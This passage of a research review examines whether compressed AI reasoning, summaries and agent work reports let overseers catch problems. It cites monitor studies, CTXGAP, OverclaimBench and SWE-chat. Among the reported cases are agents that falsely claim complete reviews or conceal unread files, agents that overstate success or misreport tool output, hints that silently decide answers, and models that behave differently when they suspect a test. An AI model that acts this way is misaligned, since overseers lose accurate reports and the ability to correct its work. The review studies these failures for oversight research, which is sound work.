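It is also hard to tell whether training removes mentions of a hint in particular or just leaves fewer sentences of every kind. One possible control is to take the original model's long reasoning, delete sentences at random until it is as short as the trained model's, and see how often the hint survives. If the original mentions the hint in $m$ sentences and the deletion keeps a share $q$ of all sentences, the chance that at least one mention survives is about

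$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

If 70% of the sentences in a chain of thought were cut at random, a hint mentioned once would still appear 30% of the time, and one mentioned in three sentences would still appear at least once 66% of the time. If the hint appears less often in the trained model's chains of thought than in the randomly cut ones, length alone can't explain the omission. That would be more worrying than a uniform loss, because training would be selectively removing sentences that an overseer needs.

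### Changes in the model's behaviour

Training for brevity can alter behaviour unrelated to length. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after several kinds of shortening. One of these, L1 training, lowered the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B handled safely from 68.8% to 58.8%, and raised its completion rate on harmful agent tasks from 55.5% to 61.7%. But it also improved the model's accuracy on multilingual questions and made it slightly better at recognising questions it couldn't answer. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, L1 barely affected safety but cut the share of unanswerable questions that the model recognised from 51.0% to 34.6%.

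Even adding "Be concise." to Qwen3-8B's instructions reduced its safe responses to 63.0%. But a training method that the team designed to preserve safety shortened the reasoning by 19.3% with much less loss of safety. These tests measured what the models did, not whether their reasoning was faithful. Still, they show that an overseer can't assume a model's safety test results apply after its reasoning is shortened.

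Anwar and colleagues also tested how often GPT-OSS-120B followed instructions restricting what its reasoning could contain. The shortened model's length-adjusted compliance rate was 6.1%, compared with 3.2% for the original. Both rates are low, but a model with more control over its reasoning text is better able to keep information out of it.

### Choosing which steps to summarise

A summariser doesn't change the model, but it has to select which parts of the reasoning to keep. The obvious approach is to read the text and keep the steps that look important. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* tested how well language models can identify the important steps by reading.

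The researchers defined a step's importance as its effect on the chance that the model would reach the answer it eventually gave. If $s$ is everything before the step and $a$ is the step itself, its importance is

$$A(s,a)=P(\text{same answer}\mid s,a)-P(\text{same answer}\mid s).$$

They estimated these probabilities by stopping the model at each step and letting it finish from there 50 times. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar sentences about checking for a mistake. The first had no effect, but the second led it to a sign error and raised the chance that it would give the answer it ended up with from about 52% to 94%.

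Only about 2% of steps clearly changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Language models asked to pick out these steps did poorly, and the best score was about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the estimates. Models trained specifically for the task did better, but mostly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important in responses with wrong answers, compared with only 8% to 16% in responses with right answers. The gap may be partly an artefact, because the important step in wrong responses was often the one that stated the final answer, which is easy to spot.

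A summariser that judges steps only by reading them will therefore probably leave out many that affected the answer. It is likely to do worst on correct answers, which is a problem for overseers because most of the work they approve looks correct. Measuring each step's importance directly would take a lot of compute, since a chain of thought with 300 steps would need 15,000 extra completions.

Keeping only the steps that score as important wouldn't produce a good summary either. A calculation can score zero because the model would have made it anyway, even when a reader needs it to follow the argument. The experiments also used small models on maths problems, mostly with their longer reasoning mode turned off, so the exact figures may not apply to a frontier model's reasoning about code.

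The same work also tested a small model on 100 moral dilemmas, and 58% of its responses contained at least one important step. When the prompt included a hint about the answer, the figure dropped to 15%, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. In most of these cases, the hint had apparently determined the answer before the reasoning began. An accurate summary of that reasoning would give the overseer reasons that had no effect on the answer.

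### Shortening the text for an AI monitor

In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another model shortens a chain of thought after it has been written. Their monitor, OwlSight, is a small language model that reads a chain of thought and judges whether it shows a behaviour the user describes. The description can be specific, such as leaking a certain email address, or general, such as any breach of privacy. The researchers had DeepSeek-v4-flash shorten each chain of thought and gave OwlSight both versions.

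They also call their score g-mean², but it is simpler than the one used for hints. It is the share of bad cases the monitor catches times the share of innocent cases it clears, on a scale from 0 to 100. A monitor that gets 84% of each right scores about 70. After the rewriting, the average score over 11 kinds of behaviour fell from 69.6 to 65.5 for specific descriptions and from 66.8 to 60.8 for general ones.

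The effect varied widely by category, which the averages don't show. With specific descriptions, the score fell from 84 to 72 for sabotage and from 76 to 69 for privacy, but hardly changed for hallucination. Yan and colleagues suggest that shortening removes details of the reasoning that evidence of sabotage and privacy breaches may depend on.

This is close to a best case for a summariser. The researchers told the rewriting model to preserve the answer, facts, numbers and steps the argument depended on, then checked that it had kept the answer and key steps. A summariser with a strict length limit can't always preserve all of this. The test also can't detect influences that the original reasoning never mentioned, such as the former employee's comment.

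Wording mattered as much as length. In a second test, the rewriting model replaced telling phrases with more neutral ones but kept the meaning. With specific descriptions, the score for detecting sycophancy, or deferring to what a user wants to hear, fell from 75 to 34, whereas shortening had lowered it only to 73. The rewriting deliberately removed cues that the monitor might use, but a summariser that writes in a neutral, professional tone could remove some of them by accident.

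### Summaries that providers display

Very little research compares the summaries that providers display with the reasoning behind them, largely because providers hide that reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a security paper, makes the most direct comparison. It found that the displayed summaries for Claude models were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning. One summary covered only the closing part of the reasoning, about how to format the answer, and left out all the mathematics. In nine of 18 traces from Claude Opus, the hidden reasoning stated the answer before deriving it. A summary that put the derivation first would hide this, and an overseer might think the model got its answer from the derivation. These examples are too few to show how often displayed summaries mislead.

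The answers that users see provide some indirect evidence. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested models from several families and found that they often acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but left it out of the visible answer. This evidence is indirect because a final answer isn't a summary of the reasoning. For many users, though, the answer is the only account they get, and it can omit the acknowledgment that would have warned them.

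Hidden reasoning also weakens the research. If a displayed summary doesn't mention a hint, an outside researcher can't tell whether the model never wrote about it or the summariser left it out. The manager has the same problem with the billing agent. If a summary omits the former employee's comment, the comment may have had no influence, the agent may have concealed its influence, or the summariser may have treated it as a minor detail. A provider could check the last possibility by comparing the summary with the raw text.

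A manager without that access could ask the agent to write out its reasoning in its visible response. But *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* found systematic differences between hidden and visible reasoning in six reasoning models, including in how much the models checked their work and how often they backtracked. For some of the models, one or two such features were enough to tell the two apart more than 90% of the time. The manager would be reading a new account of the job, which might omit doubts and reversals in the hidden reasoning.

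## Reporting long agent work in a short account

When an agent finishes a long job, it normally writes a work report describing what it did and found. Yang and colleagues explain that this is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work, because many developers now hand over a task and return when it is done. They never see the individual steps, and some barely review the code either. Other agents depend on reports too. An agent that resumes a job in a new session has only written records of the earlier work, and an agent that gives parts of a job to subagents (helper agents that it starts) gets back condensed summaries.

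Reading the full record would take far longer. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the record of an agent working on a single software issue averaged about 167,000 characters, equivalent to 28,000 words of ordinary prose, and would take about two hours to read. The agent's reports averaged 6,600 characters and would take about five minutes. The billing agent's five-hour job would probably produce a much longer record.

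### How CTXGAP works

Xu and colleagues built the CTXGAP benchmark to measure retention, which is how much of the information in the full record a reader can recover from the reports. They used 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues in open-source Python projects with hidden tests that check whether a fix works. For each task, the agent received four successive instructions: investigate without changing any code, implement a fix, run tests and report the result, and assess the remaining risk. The researchers took a snapshot after each instruction, for a total of 148.

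At each snapshot, a language model called HY4-preview read the full record and extracted individual facts, such as a failed attempt, a decision or a remaining risk. It rated each fact's importance from 1 (trivial) to 3, which meant that a user who didn't know the fact might give different instructions or reach a different judgment. The researchers discarded the trivial facts, and the model wrote questions and reference answers about a sample of the rest.

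The same model then answered every question three times from the reports and three times from the full record, without seeing the reference answers. A separate call to the model gave each answer full, half or no credit. The researchers kept 4,799 of the 4,855 questions and dropped most of the others because the model couldn't answer them even from the full record.

The sample covered some kinds of fact more thoroughly than others, so the score corrects for this:

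$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{N_i}{n_i}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the average credit for question $i$, $N_i$ is the number of facts at the snapshot of the kind that question asks about, and $n_i$ is the number of questions about that kind of fact. If a snapshot had 20 facts about risks and the researchers asked about five, each of those questions would count four times.

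| What the model read | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal window | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| The full record without the reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| The full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The gap between the reports and the full record is 40.7 percentage points, but the reports preserved a lot for being only about 4% as long. A manager who reads only the latest report, however, gets less than a quarter of the answers. The agent's reasoning made up over a third of the full record but added less than four points, so most of the facts were also available from its actions, their results and its comments. That is mildly reassuring when a provider hides the reasoning, although a log of actions is still a poor guide to the agent's motives.

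The gap was almost as large when the work had succeeded. In 30 of the 37 tasks, the final code passed the hidden tests. At the last snapshot of these 30 tasks, the model scored 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the full record, a gap of 34.8 points. The agent had just assessed the remaining risk, as instructed, so its reports should have been at their most informative.

The Django risk from the first section is an example of this loss. The agent had found that an ordinary password change could lead to the server error, not only a change to the site's secret key. The error affected sites whose custom user accounts defined the older of the two functions Django needed but not the newer one. When asked why the risk was wider than it first seemed, the model answered correctly all three times from the full record and never from the reports. People change passwords often, so a maintainer would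 probably want to know this before accepting the code.

Other omissions look harmless. In a task on the testing tool pytest, the agent temporarily undid its changes to compare the new code with the old, but its command crashed before any test ran. It restored the changes and repeated the comparison successfully, but reported only the final result. CTXGAP gave the failed first attempt the same top importance rating as the Django risk, although many supervisors would not mind its omission.

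### Facts the report mentions but doesn't explain

Two people examined 195 of the facts that the model had failed to recover from the reports. One attributed 55.4% of the loss, and the other 59.2%, to facts that a report mentioned without enough detail to answer the question. They attributed 42.1% and 33.7% to facts that the reports never mentioned. Given the margins of error, mentions with too little detail may not account for a majority of the loss, but they were the largest category in both people's estimates. Both put the fake database test from the first section in this category.

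This is likely because naming an activity takes only a few words, while giving its purpose, conditions and result takes many more. The writer also already knows the details, so a brief label can seem complete. If the billing agent writes "I adjusted the refund tests", the manager still doesn't know that it switched them off.

Xu and colleagues checked whether mentions help by adding text to the reports for 99 of these facts. Adding another related mention had no detectable effect (−0.2 points). Adding evidence from the record instead raised scores 18.9 points above those with the added mention. The study's design accounts for part of this advantage, because the researchers chose the evidence while looking at the answer, and some of it contained much of the answer's wording. When they excluded the cases with the most overlap, the advantage was 13.8 points. A test that only counts whether a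 report mentions each event would therefore overestimate how much a reader can learn from the report.

### Better reports of the same length

Some of the loss comes from how agents use the space they have. For 129 of the snapshots, a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length. An ordinary rewrite raised the score by 8.3 points, and a rewrite aimed at the kinds of facts that reports tend to lose raised it by 8.5. The 0.2-point difference is too small to mean anything. An agent might not achieve the same gain on its own, because the rewriter could reread the whole job after it ended.

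Extra length helps only if it adds missing facts. In a separate test on tasks not used in the design work, Xu and colleagues added a summary to the original reports. An ordinary summary, with a median length of about 1,600 characters, raised the average score from 51.2% to 51.8%. Longer summaries of about 5,700 characters, aimed at commonly missing facts, raised it to 68.6%. A targeted summary slightly shorter than the ordinary one reached 56.4%, so the choice of facts mattered as well as the length.

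### Whether supervisors need the missing facts

Because a supervisor doesn't need every fact in a log, the researchers checked whether the losses mattered by having two language models separately judge which of 200 questions would help someone supervise the work. On the 125 scored questions that both models considered relevant, the gap was 36.1 points. In a simulation, a model acting as supervisor was 18.9 points more likely to change its next instruction after learning a fact missing from the reports than after learning one it could already have known. There was much less evidence that the new instructions used the particular fact.

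No human supervisor took part in the test. People checked samples of the grading and the reports, but HY4-preview wrote the questions, answered them and did much of the grading. A model may prefer questions about exact names and numbers, which short reports naturally leave out. This doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, since the gap was still 36.9 points on 74 questions that didn't depend on such details. A separate version of the test using only DeepSeek models produced a similar overall gap of 39.8 points. The 37 tasks were easier than those in the researchers' wider collection, where another 39 tasks had a gap of 46.2 points.

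There is strong evidence that reports lose a lot of information about the work, but much weaker evidence about how often a person would make a worse decision as a result.

### Claiming a complete review

The CTXGAP gap can exist even if every sentence in a report is true. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked instead at whether agents tell the truth about how much work they have done. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five review jobs: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, checking a set of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing the configuration of cloud infrastructure, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release.

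Each model can handle the text of all the files in a job at once, so reading them all is feasible. The agent is told to explain how it scoped its review and is not pressured to lie. The researchers tested eight proprietary models in their makers' own command-line tools and four open-weight models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They ran each model 20 times on each of five jobs, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs in total.

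A program then checked which files each agent had opened. It counted a file as opened if even one line found only in that file appeared in the results of commands run by the agent or its subagents. Even by this generous test, 67.9% of runs left at least one requested file unread. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the final response in each of these runs with the list of unread files. In 52.8% of them, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. The researchers call both kinds of response misleading, and together they account for 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

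The rate varied from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also misled users in different ways. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs but failed to disclose the gap in 54. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models weren't detectably more honest about incomplete reviews.

Each job also contained between one and four planted defects, so the researchers could measure what the unread files cost the user.

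| Coverage and final response | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Left files unread and didn't disclose it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. The obvious cause is that they hadn't read the relevant text. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the evidence and only 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed defects most often, partly because such admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. But their users knew the review was unfinished and could look further.

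Even a truthful claim to have opened every file would not guarantee a careful review. Among the runs that passed the one-line test for every file, 17.8% had read fewer than half the lines.

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether subagents help, in 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models. Agents that had to use subagents were more likely to open every file than agents that weren't allowed to use them. But when their reviews were still incomplete, 83% to 100% of runs were misleading, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this rate was higher than without subagents. One possible reason is that the main agent repeats whatever its subagents tell it. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

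These percentages probably overstate how often agents mislead people across all their work. The researchers built large, interconnected sets of files because simpler sets didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The results are most relevant to long, tedious reviews, where a supervisor is also least likely to repeat the reading.

### False claims in everyday coding sessions

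Yang and colleagues studied ordinary sessions instead of test jobs, using SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. They first looked for cases in which a user challenged a claim in a report and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 claims from these cases into four categories with eleven subtypes. The shares below add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

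| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent tested a plugin with a simulated client and told the user that it should start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent filtered a code checker's output down to the line giving the number of files checked, then reported "All clean". |
| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for silent audio, but nothing it had observed singled that component out. |
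| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was in a proposed code change that had been merged an hour before the fix existed. |

Overstated success has three subtypes. In the largest, with 110 claims, the agent called work complete when a required part was missing. In another 71, the agent promised something that didn't hold under the stated conditions. For example, one agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100. In the other 56, the agent treated an intermediate step, such as a passing test, as proof that the whole feature worked.

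These claims are hard to spot because real work often accompanies them. In one session, the agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the user's proposed change still showed conflicts. A manager who checked the tests would have missed the error, because the tests did pass.

The taxonomy covers only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted, so subtler kinds may be missing or underrepresented. It also doesn't show how common false claims are. To estimate that, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 435 reports and compared them with the logs of the work they described. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 100 had two or more. Some claims couldn't be settled from the records, so the true share in this sample may be higher. The developers had all chosen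 to publish their logs, and the figure might differ for company projects.

When users challenged a false claim, correcting it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes.

### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a checker that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a complete report with the relevant log of the work before it. It picks out the claims it can check, looks for evidence about each one, and labels the claim faithful or unfaithful, giving its reasons. The taxonomy guides what it looks for, such as a test result from an older version of the code.

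The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. They compared it with GPT-6 Astra, which was given the same material and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

| Measure | FaithDetector | One-sentence request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall, $R$) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision, $P$) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

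The F1 score combines precision and recall as

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

FaithDetector's macro-F1 of 93.1% is the average of its F1 scores for unfaithful claims (88.9%) and faithful claims (97.2%). The average therefore slightly overstates how well the checker detects unfaithful claims, which is the harder and more important task. It still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight.

The detector caught a claim that a list had "infinite scroll", when the code loaded more items only after the user clicked a button. It also raised an alarm because the agent hadn't confirmed that an installation command created a certain file. The people labelling the claims had accepted this one, since the command normally creates the file. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share some of the detector's errors. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the taxonomy.

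FaithDetector starts from the claims in the report, so it isn't designed to find important events the report leaves out, such as the billing agent disabling refund tests.

### What more space can fix

A longer report could restore some of the omitted details that CTXGAP measures, such as the conditions for the Django error, but it would also have room for more false claims. As the first section explained, false claims rarely result from a lack of space. The agent that tested the plugin could have written "Works with a simulated client; not yet tested in the real program" instead of saying that it should start normally. An agent that had read 12 of 30 files could say so in one short sentence. The undisclosed gaps in OverclaimBench are omissions, but lack of space hardly excuses them, because the instructions asked how the agent had scoped its review.

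Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible. If the people or models that score an agent's work during training see only a convincing report, they may reward a false claim of completion as highly as real completion, and an honest admission of failure less than either. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed similar grading for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI then included impossible tasks in training and rewarded honest admissions of failure. GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

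Penalising only false claims could lead agents to omit more, because an agent that reports less has fewer chances to be wrong. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, including a chart button where it had not added one. Deleting the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the work the agent had done. They propose scoring three versions of a report on the same job: one that overstates the work, one that is accurate, and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same credit for the work, but only the accurate one should get a high score for reporting.

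### Evidence on newer models

AI companies' own tests suggest that newer models misreport less often in some situations. Digital Applied (2026) summarises results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Models had to summarise a coding session in which tests failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

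The same model, Fable 5, was misleading in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The two evaluations may require different things of a model. A failed test is visible in the session, so an honest summary only has to report it. An unread file is easier to miss, because the agent has to compare the files it opened with those it was supposed to open. A low rate of dishonesty about visible failures therefore gives a manager little assurance that the agent will disclose what it never looked at.

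Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have completed a task. But it is less honest under pressure. It complies more often than other recent Claude models when a developer instructs it to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be low.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as OpenAI's Sol model. Those flags cover every kind of misaligned behaviour, so the drop in false reports may have been larger or smaller.

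Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the newest Claude models clearer communicators than their predecessors. Clearer reports aren't necessarily more accurate, and tests of the models' honesty are becoming harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the Mythos 5.2 system card, which reports signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The card gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, so the model could be less honest in ordinary work than in the audits.

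## What people understand and which errors they catch

The tests of agents' reports used a language model as the reader. Experiments with people have mostly used simpler systems than coding agents, but they directly test whether readers notice errors. They show that someone can understand an explanation well enough to predict a model's output and still miss the model's mistakes.

### Pricing apartments with a model's help

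Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated what apartments had sold for, nearly all with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same prediction from the model. The model used either two of the facts or all eight. The screen either displayed its coefficients, which are the amounts each fact adds to the price, or hid them. In dollars, the two-feature model was

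$$\text{price}=350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-260{,}000.$$

This formula is the whole model, so showing it gives a very short and completely faithful explanation. In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions better than the other three groups did, by about 0.9 standard deviations. This large effect confirms that a short, visible model is easy to simulate.

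The test of error correction used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds as much for a third bathroom as for the first, so its price for this 726-square-foot apartment, \$1,516,000, was far too high. People who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't. The table shows the reported test results converted to standard deviations.

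| Experiment | People | Main difference in design | Harm from visible coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before seeing the model | None detected |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People didn't guess the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | None detected |

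These effects are small to moderate, but they contradict the common expectation that seeing inside a model helps people catch its errors. The harm came from displaying the coefficients. The number of features had little effect on how well people corrected the model, so the results don't show that short explanations hide errors.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload caused the harm, because people who were busy with the coefficients overlooked the strange layout. Another possible cause is anchoring, in which a number people have just considered pulls their next estimate towards it. People who saw the formula had just guessed the model's inflated price accurately. People who couldn't see it guessed too low, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, and this mistake may have helped them by giving them a lower anchor. But the harm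 remained in the fourth experiment, which had no guessing step, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

The warning in the fourth experiment almost removed the difference. With it, the harm was zero for the three-bathroom apartment and a statistically unreliable 0.16 for an even stranger one with 350 square feet. The researchers could write this warning because they had designed the unusual apartments. An overseer would need a person or program that can recognise unusual cases without already knowing where the model fails.

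### Predicting a complex system

People can predict the behavior of some complex models. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a social media feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining the ranking. After practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

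The researchers expected people to succeed only when an algorithm's underlying concept came readily to mind, formed a single idea, and matched the way people would apply it themselves. Accuracy averaged 85% for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the rest, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model's ratings of writing quality met the conditions despite the model's complexity. Ranking posts by their share of commas is far simpler, but it failed the first condition because few people would think of it.

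This is encouraging for short explanations, since "ranks posts by writing quality" is only five words. But the third condition limits how much this kind of understanding can help an overseer. People predict a model well when it does what they would do, and many errors occur when it does something else. The manager who reads that the billing agent's code "rounds to the nearest cent" can predict most invoices by imagining sensible rounding, but will be wrong about any invoice the code handles strangely.

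People can predict an algorithm's rankings correctly without knowing its real rule, just as a surrogate model can match a system's answers for the wrong reasons. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described their algorithm's rule accurately or nearly so. Another 8% predicted at least 80% of rankings correctly but described a rule that had little or nothing to do with the real one. Some could do this because posts with many likes also tend to have many reposts and replies.

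### Completeness, new terms and length

Kulesza and colleagues measured how accurately people could describe a music recommender after using it. The recommender chose songs with 100 decision trees, each a branching series of tests on features such as loudness and tempo. The most sound explanations described this method and showed some of the trees, while less sound ones substituted a single tree or a single test. More complete explanations covered more of the rest of the process, such as how the system found listeners with similar tastes.

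Three of the four best descriptions came from people whose explanations were high in both soundness and completeness, while some of the worst came from people whose explanations were high in soundness but low in completeness. People understood how the system chose artists better when their explanations were more complete but worse when they were more sound, possibly because the complicated tree diagrams took attention away from everything else. However, the three people who trusted their explanations least had all seen the low-soundness, one-feature version.

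Completeness therefore seems to matter more for building an accurate picture of a system. But the study had only 17 participants, spread over four combinations, and none of them had to catch a mistake. They were also poor judges of completeness. All of them at some point assumed the recommender used information it didn't have, such as lyrics, even though they had a full list of its inputs.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested what makes rules slow to use. Their rules described the food preferences and medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so people couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra concept added about six. Repeating terms had no reliable effect. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a concept separately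 and then referred to it by name than when the rules spelled it out each time. So if the billing agent coins the term "legacy mode" to save space, its report may take longer to understand.

More complex rules barely affected accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed. The analysis kept only 367 of 900 recruits, mainly because the others failed practice questions. These results describe careful readers with plenty of time, and an overseer in a hurry might make more mistakes instead of taking longer. People also found it harder to work out whether changing an input would affect the answer than to work out the answer itself. An overseer needs to answer that harder question to find a condition that triggers a fault.

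### Faults nobody is looking for

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. One model distinguished huskies from wolves using the background instead of the animal. After three rounds of training, people who had seen the best heatmaps correctly predicted its answers to new images 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen only the images and answers. The heatmaps were hidden during the test, so people must have learned something about the model.

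Heatmaps didn't help with a model that often confused two species of fox. The researchers suggest this is because a heatmap shows where the relevant detail is but not what it is. If it highlights a fox's ears, for example, the viewer still doesn't know which ear shape the model associates with which species. Across the three tasks in the study, a standard measure of faithfulness poorly predicted which heatmaps helped people, and some of the least helpful methods had the best scores.

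The model that relied on backgrounds had learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in its training data but has no real connection to the right answer. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes tests on models deliberately trained to use such patterns. In a user study, the researchers told only some practitioners which patterns might be present. The researchers concluded that explanations can reveal a model's reliance on a visible pattern if the practitioner knows about it in advance, but they found no method that could conclusively detect unknown patterns.

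*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may also work for unknown patterns, and proposes a way to score the methods. A good score would mean that an explanation contains a sign of the problem. A person would still have to recognise that sign, which is hard for someone who doesn't already suspect something like the bank's surname rule.

### Explanations written by language models

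Language models' fluent explanations can encourage overreliance, which means accepting a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. People gave the correct answer 17.2% of the time when the model's wrong answer came with an explanation, less often than when it came without one.

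*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite for questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. When people saw a language model's explanation, they corrected just under half of its wrong answers (47.5%), compared with 27.5% when they saw only its answer. They also agreed with its correct answers more often (89.2% compared with 62.5%). Overall, people with explanations answered 72.5% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for the model alone.

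These results may differ because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument, while an explanation of a factual claim can sound equally convincing and give the reader nothing to check it against. Most work reports also lack this information. For example, a manager can't tell from the sentence "I tested the refund code" whether the test took place.

Explanations often increase people's confidence more than their understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling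 right answers from wrong ones.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated summaries of reasoning by DeepSeek R1, an open model, as easier to understand than the original text. That is useful, but a summary could get the same rating and still omit an important error, which is a reason to be cautious about readability ratings.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared explanations of 42 to 150 words. They asked 24 people to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. People recognised wrong answers about 25% of the time with a short explanation, 54% with a medium one and 31% with a long one. Length made much less difference when the answer was right, which people recognised 72%, 81% and 80% of the time.

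This is weak evidence for a best length. Only seven of the 15 answers were wrong, an average of two or three for each length, and the researchers didn't write short, medium and long explanations of the same answer. The medium-length group may have had the easiest errors. The errors were also unusual. The researchers changed only the conclusion and left sound reasoning before it, so the explanation contained the evidence against its own conclusion.

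What an explanation contains may matter more than its length. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports a study in which people learned a problem-solving strategy. Brief explanations by experts, which focused on the main rule, helped participants who started out stronger. Longer explanations by a language model were no better than learning on one's own, although language models had rated them highly.

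### Omissions are harder to notice than false statements

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested which errors people notice in a chain of thought. Each of the 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or contained a deliberate error, and participants said whether they had found an error. They also rated their agreement with the model's verdict and their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

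| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Important step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

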